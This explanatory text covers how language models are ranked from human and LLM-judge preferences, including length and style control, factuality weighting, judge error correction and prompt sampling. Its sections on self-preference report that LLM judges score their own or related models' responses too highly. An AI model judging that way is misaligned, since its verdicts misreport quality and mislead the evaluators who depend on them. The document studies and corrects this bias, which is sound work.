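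This is clearly a flaw in RewardBench, because its labels are supposed to record which response is better, and brevity isn't what makes those responses better. The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret because its labels are human votes, which a preference-based metric is supposed to predict. Under Chen and colleagues' theory, surface features should predict human votes less well than labels that follow from how a dataset was built, yet they predicted MT-Bench's labels best. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell whether their theory is incomplete or human preference on this task is largely a preference for length.

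When length and formatting predict people's votes, there are at least three possible explanations. People may like long, tidy responses, in which case a metric should reward them. Or voters may be in a hurry and pick whatever looks thorough. Their votes would then be accurate records of what they chose, but poor evidence of what they would choose after reading both responses properly. Finally, better responses may also tend to be longer or formatted differently. A longer solution to a mathematics problem may contain a step that the shorter one skips, and a stronger model may have recognizable formatting habits. Formatting could then predict the votes even if no voter cared about it. A judge that relied on formatting would do well until a weaker model picked up the same habits.

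The 67.4% probably also overstates the role of form. The third program used runs of three to five characters, long enough to recognize a word such as "sorry". A response containing that word may well be a refusal, and voters can dislike a refusal for its content.

Chen and colleagues emphasize that surface features look much more useful when a program compares pairs than when it labels single responses. Most of that contrast arises because they report the results for pairs as percentages and the results for single responses as agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the corrected scale, agreement on MT-Bench rises only from 0.30 for single responses to 0.35 for pairs, and on RewardBench it falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The percentages for pairs are still a useful baseline, since they show that a judge that agrees with 70% of the MT-Bench votes does much better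 than guessing but barely better than a program that uses surface features and can't assess the answers.

An experiment could test whether voters respond to quality or to surface features by showing them the same response with and without headings, or the same content at two lengths. If the votes change, people care about the form itself. Giving voters more time, or asking them to explain their choice, would show whether the preference persists when they read carefully.

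### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry fit

Without such an experiment, evaluators usually estimate the effect of style from ordinary votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added it to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz)),

where a and b are the models' scores, γ is the effect of length on voters, and z is the difference in length divided by the total length of both responses. Dividing by the total makes z reflect the relative difference. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The full version has similar terms for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. A computer fits these effects and the models' scores together, from all the votes.

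Suppose A's responses are typically three times as long as B's, so z is 0.5, and A wins 60% of their battles. The log-odds of 60% are about 0.41. If the estimate of γ from all the votes is 1, the difference in length accounts for 0.5 of the log-odds, which is more than A's lead. The adjusted scores put B ahead by about 0.09, and the formula predicts that A would win 48% of battles between responses of equal length.

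We can estimate γ only if the difference in length between responses varies. If A and B were the only models and A's responses were always exactly three times as long, a strong preference for long responses would explain the votes just as well as A being a strong model. Arena has hundreds of models whose responses vary in length from prompt to prompt, which makes the two effects much easier to separate.

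The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time in Arena's ranking, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on a subset of hard prompts. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

In the original AlpacaEval, models could raise their win rate against a fixed baseline model by writing longer responses. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, by Dubois and colleagues, fitted a regression to the LLM judge's verdicts and reported the win rate it predicted for responses of equal length.

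If a judge favors long responses more than people do, reducing the effect of length on its scores brings them closer to human preferences. Removing the effect entirely can go too far, because people may also like some extra length. Human votes have no such error to correct, so the same adjustment moves the score away from what voters preferred.

A style-controlled score can therefore break preference-consistency even when every vote is genuine. Suppose voters prefer each of two emails to the anchor's email with probability 0.60, but one of the two is twice as long as the other. If γ is positive, the longer email gets the lower adjusted score, although voters like both equally. The adjusted score estimates how the models would compare if their responses looked alike, which may be useful if, for example, a company plans to rewrite every response in its house style. The unadjusted score is the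 right one for readers who will see the responses as written.

This objection doesn't apply to Arena's correction for voters who favour the response on the left. A response's position on the screen isn't part of the response, so correcting for it can't remove credit for anything the model did well.

### When style control removes quality

The adjusted score can also be wrong for someone who wants to ignore style, because longer responses often have more substance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes a response both longer and better.

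Suppose models A and B are equally good, except that A shows its working on 80% of prompts and B on 20%, independently of each other. Showing the working doubles the length of a response. When only one response shows it, voters choose that response 70% of the time, and otherwise they split evenly. A then wins 62% of the battles. But whenever only one response shows its working, that response is also the longer one, so a γ of about 2.54 explains every result without any difference between the models. After length control, A and B tie, and A gets no credit for showing its working, even though voters wanted the working and didn't care about length.

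More votes wouldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of showing working, because the two always occur together in this example. The evaluator would need long responses without working, or short ones with it. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomized trials for this reason.

Tone can be even harder to separate from substance. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) extended the regression to emojis and to five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive, with Gemini 2.0 Flash labelling the tone of each response. With these controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but mildly negative responses also beat neutral ones 65% of the time, and very negative ones did so 54% of the time. Arena suggests that many of the users who preferred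 negative responses had asked the model to make fun of them. For those users, a harsh tone was part of a good answer because it followed their instructions.

The effect of style also depends on the prompts. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on searches differently from votes on ordinary chats, and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search leaderboard. A single γ for all prompts can overcorrect for some uses and undercorrect for others.

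Which features to control for depends on how the reader will use the ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. People dislike waiting, so speed is part of their real preference. A company that will run the model on its own computers may still want to exclude speed, because its users will face different delays.

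Controlling for length can also remove most of the difference between models. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared five small models' answers to 11,528 Reddit questions using BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer matches human replies and doesn't involve preferences. All five models had instructions to write fewer than 50 words, but their average answer lengths ranged from 12 to 33 words. On one version of the score, the largest gap between two models was 0.63 standard deviations, and controlling for length reduced it to 0.09. Nearly all of the gap was therefore associated with length, but it wasn't necessarily spurious, because a 33-word answer may have covered points that a 12-word answer had no room for.

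### When voters prefer the less accurate model

Many supporters of style control worry that a polished response will hide mistakes. Style is only an indirect sign of mistakes, since a long, well-formatted response can be entirely correct. In July 2026, Arena launched a factuality ranking, an optional setting on its text and search leaderboards, that checks for mistakes directly.

Arena takes a random sample of battles and extracts the claims that someone could verify on the web, such as the age of a president, leaving out opinions and details of invented stories. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of carefully checked claims. The response with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties if those claims are true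 overall and loses if they are false.

The ranking then combines both kinds of result. A computer looks for the Bradley–Terry scores that minimize

(1 − w) × (penalty on the votes) + w × (penalty on the factuality results),

plus a small term that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The default weight w is 25%.

The effect of this weight depends on how close the models are. With only two models, A and B, and each model's penalty averaged over its own battles, B overtakes an A that wins 60% of the votes only if A's average factuality result is below 20%. If A wins 51% of the votes, that threshold rises to 47%. Arena's top text model had a win rate of about 51% against the runner-up in November 2026, so even a modest difference in accuracy could change which model comes first.

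Arena labelled more than two million claims for the launch, and about 87% of the claims in text chats were true. Models that did well on votes were only slightly more likely to do well on factuality. As the weight on factuality increases, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall sharply. Arena concludes that people generally prefer Anthropic's models, but that OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual. It says one reason for such differences is that a long response full of facts can look comprehensive and win the vote despite its errors.

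LLM judges can have a similar problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports no correlation between their preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

The factuality score also has weaknesses. It averages over claims, so a response with one true claim beats a response with nine true claims and one false one, even if the false claim is trivial and the other nine are useful. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic" and warns that ranking on factuality alone would favour models that say nothing. The 25% weight is also a matter of judgement. Arena scales the factuality results to vary as much as the votes do. This makes the two easy to combine but doesn't measure how much users care about accuracy. Because the verdicts come from search agents, an evaluator should also test them for invariance and sensitivity, for instance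 by changing one correct date in a response and checking that the probability drops.

The combined score no longer measures only preference, so a reader who wants to know which model people like should leave the setting off. An evaluator who cares about accuracy but doesn't want to choose a weight could show voters the fact-check results before they vote. The voters would then decide whether one wrong date matters more than a clearer explanation. The resulting win rate would reflect the choices of informed voters, which may differ from those of people who use the model without a fact-checker.

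## How errors on single comparisons change the ranking of models

An LLM judge that favours long or polished responses will get some comparisons wrong. These errors do not change the ranking if they affect every model in the same way, but they can reverse it if they help one model more than another, even when the judge agrees with most human votes.

### Why the right order isn't enough

Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it gives the better of any two responses the higher score. With r for the true reward and r̂ for the reward model's estimate, this means that for any two responses

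(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0.

A ranking of models depends on how strongly people prefer each response, whereas picking the best of several drafts depends only on their order. Suppose that on 60% of prompts, 55% of voters prefer model A's response to model B's, and on the other 40%, 95% of voters prefer B's. A's win rate is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so B is ahead. A judge that always picks the more popular response orders every pair correctly, but it gives A the win on 60% of prompts and so ranks A first. It agrees with 71% of individual votes, the most any judge could achieve here by naming a winner. But it agrees with 94% of the votes for A and only 58% of the votes for B, because A wins narrowly and loses heavily.

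Order consistency is also hard to verify, because the true rewards are hidden and annotators make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to order two responses correctly when the responses differ more in quality. In one of their examples, the quality of a model's responses follows a bell curve and annotators order about 67% of pairs correctly. Increasing the variance in quality tenfold raises this share only to 84%.

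They also prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels must mostly agree with the true order, but the requirements are strict. With plausible constants in their bound (ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1), the reward model must match 99.5% of the labels, and the annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on every pair. Even then, the bound guarantees the correct order for only 70% of pairs. The annotators in the example are far less reliable than the bound requires.

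### Equal and unequal errors

Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, describe a judge by how often it confuses wins, draws and losses. Without draws, their model needs only two numbers for each language model under evaluation:

- s₁ is the share of the model's true wins that the judge counts as wins;
- s₀ is the share of its true losses that the judge counts as losses.

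A true win here is a comparison in which the human voter chose the model's response. If the model's true win rate against the anchor is p, the judge will report a win rate of

q = s₁·p + (1 − s₀)(1 − p).

The first term counts the wins that the judge recognizes, and the other counts the losses that it mistakes for wins.

Suppose A has a true win rate of 0.52 and B has 0.48, and the judge has s₁ = s₀ = 0.8 for both. The formula becomes q = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the measured win rates are 0.512 for A and 0.488 for B. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 2.4, or 60% of its true size. The evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to tell the models apart with the same confidence, which is usually affordable because a judge's verdicts cost little.

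Now suppose that the judge still has 0.8 and 0.8 for A, but s₁ = 0.85 and s₀ = 0.75 for B. It reports

0.85 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.538

for B and 0.512 for A, so B moves ahead. The judge is right on 80.0% of A's comparisons and 79.8% of B's. An evaluator who checked only its accuracy would see no difference between the models, and collecting more verdicts would only make the wrong order look more certain.

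Accuracy can't reveal the problem because it combines errors in both directions. The judge overstates a model's win rate by the share of comparisons it wrongly counts as wins minus the share it wrongly counts as losses. For B, these shares are 13.0% and 7.2%, so its reported win rate is 5.8 points too high. For A, they are 9.6% and 10.4%, so its reported win rate is 0.8 points too low. The difference of 6.6 points is larger than A's true lead of 4, so the judge ranks B above A.

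Errors on single comparisons don't change the ranking if s₁ and s₀ are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, because the reported win rate then always rises with the true one. When every model faces the same anchor, s₁ and s₀ can differ from each other. In a direct contest between A and B, they must be equal, because A's losses are B's wins.

A judge must be extremely accurate to guarantee the correct order of two models with similar win rates. A judge with accuracy a can overstate one model's win rate by at most 1 − a and understate the other's by the same amount, so the order is guaranteed to be correct if the true gap exceeds 2(1 − a). For a gap of 4 percentage points, this requires accuracy above 98%. Larger gaps require less accuracy, and a judge with unequal errors on the two models may still rank a strong model above a weak one.

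Equal error is hard to achieve because a judge that favors neither model can still have different error rates for them if they win by different margins. Deriu and colleagues' model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on which response people preferred, not on how difficult the comparison is. In the example of narrow wins and heavy losses, the judge applied the same rule to every pair and still recognized many more of A's wins than B's.

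### How often the errors are unequal

Deriu and colleagues found that the error rates differed for each pair of systems they tested. They compared rankings from automated metrics with human evaluations of chatbots, summaries and translations. For each pair, they checked whether the metric and the human evaluations showed a significant difference, and which system was rated better.

| Task | Same conclusion | Order reversed | Difference found only by the metric | Difference found only by people |
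|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 47% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| Summaries (relevance) | 55% | 19% | 23% | 3% |
| Translation | 52% | 7% | 31% | 10% |

The reversals are the clearest sign of unequal error. Some of the differences that only the metrics found may be real, since the metrics had far more data. In the chatbot study, each pair of systems had 1,000 automatic ratings and 50 human ones. The metrics were older tools such as BLEU and BERTScore, so these percentages may not hold for current LLM judges.

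Von Däniken and colleagues developed the point in two 2024 papers. One of them, *Favi-Score*, defines favouritism as a metric's tendency to err in favour of particular systems, and proposes a measure of it. Most of the metrics the team examined showed some favouritism, and it was strongly related to errors in the final ranking. The paper recommends reporting favouritism alongside accuracy.

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* raises the same concern about translation metrics that give each text a score. Suppose people rate system A's translations 75 on average and system B's 70, and a metric gives both systems an average of 80. The metric may rank each system's own translations perfectly and still overrate B relative to A. Evaluators usually check such metrics by their correlation with human ratings, but a high correlation doesn't rule out this error.

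### Judges that evaluate their own responses

The most studied form of unequal error is self-preference, in which an LLM judge scores its own responses higher than others that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people more accurately than chance. Fine-tuning models to change this ability also changed their self-preference, which increased roughly linearly with the ability.

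Arena found in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, which suggests a large effect. If people chose a model's response in 40% of its comparisons, a 70% increase would mean the model chose its own response in 68% of them. The increase can't be the same for every model, because if people already chose a model's responses more than 59% of the time, a 70% increase would bring the rate above 100%. But even a much smaller bias could put a judge's own model first among Arena's leading models, whose win rates against each other are mostly within a few points of 50%.

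Using a judge that isn't on the leaderboard only partly solves the problem of judges favoring their own outputs. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave higher scores to other models from the same family. A model trained on the judge's outputs can benefit in a similar way, even if another company built it.

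### When a judge's own responses are better

A judge may choose its own response because that response is better. Strong models tend to be both good writers and good judges, so a high rate of choosing their own responses isn't enough to show bias. Comparing the judge's choices with human votes, as Arena did, takes response quality into account, but voters can miss an error that a capable judge would catch. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem.

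In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming, with each pair shown in both orders. The models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, but these choices were mostly correct. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own answer.

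However, when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. The two percentages are consistent because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. If Qwen's answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons where only one answer is right, it can choose its own answer in all 96 and in three or four of the others, and about 97% of those choices will be correct. Against weak opponents, this adds only three or four points to its win rate. Against an equally strong opponent, Qwen would be wrong in half of these comparisons, and if it still chose its wrong answers 86% of the time, its win rate would be too high by as much as 43 points. The bias is therefore most dangerous in comparisons between the best models.

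Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict. An evaluator can adopt this without retraining the judge, though it takes more computing time.

Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) argue that such figures exaggerate self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably can't judge answers to it reliably, and might choose a wrong one no matter which model wrote it. They compare how often a judge wrongly votes for its own response with how often it votes for a wrong response when neither is its own. If Qwen chose other models' wrong answers 80% of the time on the same questions, only 6 of the 86 points would be due to self-preference. Puig-Hall and Oozeer estimate that accounting for this confound could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

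Open-ended requests have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues used ratings from trained human annotators to estimate quality. They had nine models answer 596 prompts and then rate all the answers. They used a regression to predict each judge's rating from the human rating, with separate terms for the judge's general leniency, its own answers and answers from its family. In one of their illustrations, the judge's rating rises by 0.8 for every point of human rating, and its own answers get a bonus of 0.25. If people rate one of the judge's answers and an answer from another model at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

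The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive bonuses, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than their human ratings warranted. Unequal error can therefore also disadvantage the judge's own model.

These estimates depend on the accuracy of the human ratings. If the ratings are noisy, the regression underestimates how closely the judge follows quality, and part of a real advantage in quality can look like self-preference. Agreement among the annotators, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low corrected figure partly to most answers getting high ratings.

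Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, replaced the annotators with two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

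They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in these pairs. To remove the effects of position and general taste in style, they subtracted a baseline computed without the judge's own answers. They excluded judges that couldn't reliably recognize the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. Asking judges to compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

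The description "equally good" is only approximate for these pairs. When the two scoring models rated the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three experts sorted a deliberately difficult set of answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, which is good for hard cases. But if both scoring models overlook the same strength in one model's answers, that model will seem biased when it correctly prefers its own.

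Self-preference also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to follow instructions that a program could check, and found little or no self-preference.

These studies try to separate a judge's preference for its own work from other reasons it might favor that work, such as ignorance or a general preference for lists. The distinction matters for understanding or retraining a judge, but an evaluator who only wants a correct ranking has to worry about all of these causes. If a judge favors lists and its own model writes many of them, the model gains an undeserved advantage over rivals whenever voters don't share that preference, even if the judge would have rewarded anyone's lists.

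### Correcting the reported win rate

An evaluator who knows s₁ and s₀ can undo the errors. Collecting the terms that contain p in the formula for the reported win rate gives

q = (1 − s₀) + p(s₁ + s₀ − 1),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − 1 + s₀) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1).

B's reported rate was 0.538, so the correction gives (0.538 − 1 + 0.75) / 0.6 = 0.48, its true win rate. If s₁ + s₀ = 1, the formula divides by zero. The judge is then just as likely to report a win when the model lost as when it won, so its verdicts contain no information about the true win rate.

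The evaluator needs to estimate s₁ and s₀ separately for each model. Using a single correction for every model can't fix a reversed ranking, because it applies the same increasing linear function to all the reported rates, which preserves their order.

| Values of s₁ and s₀ used in the correction | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.512 | 0.538 | B |
| A's values (0.80 and 0.80) for both models | 0.520 | 0.563 | B |
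| Average values (0.825 and 0.775) for both models | 0.478 | 0.522 | B |
| Each model's own values | 0.520 | 0.480 | A |

The same problem arises when a new model enters a leaderboard. An evaluator may have measured the judge's errors on last year's models, but the new model may write differently, or win and lose by different margins. The evaluator therefore needs human votes on the new model's own responses to measure the judge's errors on them. Deriu and colleagues note that this makes the correction more expensive, and hope that later methods will transfer what the evaluator learns from one pair of systems to another.

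The correction is also imprecise when the judge's error rates are estimated from few human votes. Suppose the evaluator has unlimited verdicts from the judge on B but only 200 human votes for estimating s₁ and s₀. Dividing by 0.6 magnifies the errors in these estimates, and the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points. Ignoring the judge and counting B's wins among the 200 votes would give a standard error of only 3.5 points. To benefit from the judge, the evaluator has to combine its verdicts with this direct count of human votes. Deriu and colleagues do this with a Bayesian model that starts from the human votes, adds the judge's verdicts and accounts for the uncertainty in the error rates.

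### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler way to combine them is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The evaluator runs the judge on a large set of comparisons and collects human votes on a random sample of them. The estimate is

(judge's win rate on the large set) + (human win rate on the sample − judge's win rate on the sample).

Suppose the judge reports a win rate of 0.538 for B on 100,000 comparisons. On a random sample of 500, the judge counts 269 wins for B and people count 240. The judge therefore overestimates B's win rate by 29/500, or 0.058, and the corrected estimate is 0.480.

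This method measures the judge's average error directly, so it doesn't assume that errors are independent of difficulty. It needs a random sample from the same comparisons, because if people vote only on the easy ones, the estimate will be wrong for the rest. The evaluator also needs a separate sample for each model, for the same reason as before.

When the judge is poor, the basic version can give a less precise estimate than the human votes alone. This happens, for example, when two models are evenly matched and the judge agrees with only 70% of votes. A later refinement fixes this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1. In B's case, the best weight is about 0.6.

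With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, the evaluator saves a fraction ρ² of the human votes, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes. If the two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

| Votes that the judge agrees with | Human votes saved |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 85% | 49% |
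| 90% | 64% |

The savings at the bottom of the table are hard to reach because voters disagree with each other. Yang and colleagues cite 81–82% agreement between people in MT-Bench, and a judge that agreed with individual votes that often would save about 38–41% of the votes. If voters split 70 to 30 on every pair, with half of the pairs in each model's favour, even a judge that always predicted the majority would save only 16%. That judge would be ideal for choosing responses, but the evaluator would still need many noisy votes to confirm that the judge was unbiased.

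Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a related limit for tasks with right and wrong answers in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 90% of its answers correctly. The judge then makes as many errors as the model, so its verdicts are a poor guide to how often the model fails. In the best case, where the judge's only errors are rejections of correct answers, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels are worth about 180. With a judge that graded 95% of the answers correctly, they could be worth up to 270.

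The limit applies to the comparisons that evaluators care about most, since a newly released model may well be better than any available judge. The savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were also smaller than the theoretical maximum. A judge that is much better than the models it evaluates can save more, for example when a developer uses a large model to compare several small ones.

Evaluators can also collect fewer human votes by stopping early when the winner is clear. Deriu and colleagues tested a procedure that collects votes in batches and stops for a pair of systems once the difference is significant. With human votes alone, it needed an average of 43% of the votes in the full evaluations. Adding the automated metrics lowered this to 40%, and a simulated ideal metric lowered it only to 38%. The procedure never reversed the order from the full human evaluation, and most of the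 reduction came from collecting fewer votes on easy pairs.

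## Which prompts and which people are sampled

A ranking can mislead a reader even when every vote is genuine and the judge makes no errors, because the reader's prompts may differ from the evaluator's. Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B with the same anchor on two kinds of prompt and finds these win rates:

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.70 |

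If coding makes up a share c of the prompts and writing makes up the rest, A's overall win rate is 0.40 + 0.15c and B's is 0.70 − 0.20c. A leads by 5 points on coding but trails by 30 on writing, so it comes out ahead only if c is above 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, which means more than six coding prompts for every writing prompt. A company that sells a programming assistant may well have such a mix, but B is the better choice for most other people.

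Technical questions may make up less than 86% of even a software engineer's prompts. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 580,000 prompts from a chat application run by Scale AI. Software engineers asked for help with a problem in 71% of their prompts, and 77.5% of those problems concerned technology and software. Those technical problems account for about 55% of all their prompts, and some of the rest may also have been technical.

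Real models also do better on some kinds of prompts than others. *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, reports that Llama 3 70B won around 60% of its battles against top models on open-ended creative prompts, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel. It did less well on closed reasoning questions.

Unrepresentative test tasks once misled researchers on web search. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) recall that several teams in an early search competition tested whether the links between pages could improve results, and concluded that links didn't help and probably made things worse. Links are extremely helpful in web search, but the competition's tasks and standard of relevance didn't resemble what people did on the web.

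### What Arena's visitors ask

Arena releases samples of its votes, so outsiders can check what its visitors ask. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Coding made up 25.8% of recent prompts, creative writing 11.7% and mathematics 6.9%, and 37.3% counted as hard. These categories overlap. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English.

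*Who Defines "Best"?* sorted the same conversations into 400 topics and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software or AI development. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, although the responses often differed little. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times with minor changes in wording. Visitors use this question to test models, so its frequency is little evidence of how often people need letters counted.

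The mix of prompts also changes over time, as does the model that labels them. Hard prompts and coding had become more common by mid-2025. The share of prompts labelled as instruction-following fell, which LMArena attributes mostly to a new labelling model. When the old model applied that label, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 89% for the new one. But the new model misses 30% of instruction-following prompts, while the old one missed 11%. In September 2025, the popularity of an image generator known as nano-banana brought in requests for pictures that the competing models couldn't produce, and Arena began to filter out those requests.

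Visitors write their own prompts, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that a prompt is almost never reused for another pair of models. Random pairing gives models that compete during the same weeks a similar mix of prompts. But a model that collected most of its votes last year answered a different mix from one that was added last month.

Much less is known about the voters. The key fields LMArena lists for the released data cover the conversation, the vote, and the category and style of the text, but not the voter's age, country or occupation. The prompts are only indirect evidence that many voters are developers.

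### Rankings by category

*Who Defines "Best"?* found that model rankings in most topics were similar to the overall ranking. For applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage, the rank correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. It fell to 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

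MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. That record is too lopsided to be luck, even though a search across dozens of topics will turn up some surprising results by chance. These are plain win rates with ties left out, so they don't adjust for the strength of each model's opponents.

In November 2025, Arena introduced an expert category, which selects prompts by difficulty, and occupational categories, which select them by field of work. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on general and expert prompts for 139 models on 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1,465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440. If the points work like chess ratings, Grok would win about 51% of their battles on general prompts, and Opus would win about 65% on expert ones.

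The gap between two models in one category is easier to interpret than one model's change between categories. Predicted win rates depend only on the gaps between models' scores, so a model's 85-point gain between categories depends partly on how Arena aligned the two scales. The 110-point swing between Opus and Grok doesn't depend on that alignment.

An occupational category can also nearly erase a lead, as the software and IT category did for Gemini 4 Carbon.

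### How Showdown collects votes

Arena's battle mode attracts people who have come to compare models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an application that instead collects votes during people's ordinary work. Registered users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally asks them to compare that model's next response with another model's. They can decline before either response appears, and those who agree to vote may differ from those who decline.

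| | Arena, April–July 2025 | Showdown, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the prompt comes from | A visitor starts a battle | A user is already chatting with a model |
| Coding prompts | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| English | Slightly more than half | 64.8% |
| Information about voters | None among the main released fields | Continent, education, age and, later, profession |

The two sites used different labelling models, so the coding shares are only roughly comparable. Arena has since moved closer to Showdown's approach by turning some ordinary chats into battles.

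Showdown allows each verified person one account. Users with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of the votes, so a few enthusiasts can't dominate the ranking. The users don't represent the general public. Their median age is 31, and 88.6% have a college degree. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe.

The choice of prompts may explain why Arena and Showdown disagree about "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. On Arena, the typical thinking model gained 15 points on expert prompts, while the typical non-thinking model lost 9. On Showdown, Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude models won more often on difficult prompts, but that such prompts were too rare to give them a clear advantage overall. In Scale AI's March 2026 ranking, four of the five Claude models listed in both versions ranked higher without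 thinking. Showdown's adjustment for loading time contributes to this result because thinking versions respond more slowly.

The French government also runs a public arena, which *compar:IA* (2026) describes. The arena has published a Bradley–Terry ranking since November 2025, with the caution that positions are "indicative rather than definitive" because they depend on the prompts, the population of users and who chooses to take part.

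### A judge that is weaker on some prompts

Even with the right mix of prompts, an evaluator can rank models in the wrong order if the metric is less accurate on some prompts than on others. Suppose 70% of the intended prompts are about coding and 30% are about writing. With the win rates above, A's true score is 0.505 and B's is 0.560. Suppose also that an LLM judge picks the same output as the voter 90% of the time on coding but 60% on writing, and that it treats both models alike.

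| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, according to the judge | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Writing, according to the judge | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Overall, according to the judge | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| Overall, according to voters | 0.505 | 0.560 |

The judge ranks A and B correctly on each topic but incorrectly overall. Its random errors shrink A's lead on coding to 80% of its true size and B's lead on writing to 20%, so each coding prompt in effect counts four times as much as each writing prompt. To fix this, the evaluator has to measure the judge's errors on each topic and correct each topic's result before averaging. Changing the mix of prompts would be the wrong fix because the mix was already correct.

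Judges appear to be weaker in some specialist fields. Thomas and colleagues say that in their experience LLM judges detect spam well but "seem poor at evaluating medical text". In mathematics, *Who Defines "Best"?* used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark the responses to 2,773 Arena problems with definite answers. The two models agreed on the marks for 2,143 problems, so at least one of these recent models was presumably wrong on nearly a quarter of them.

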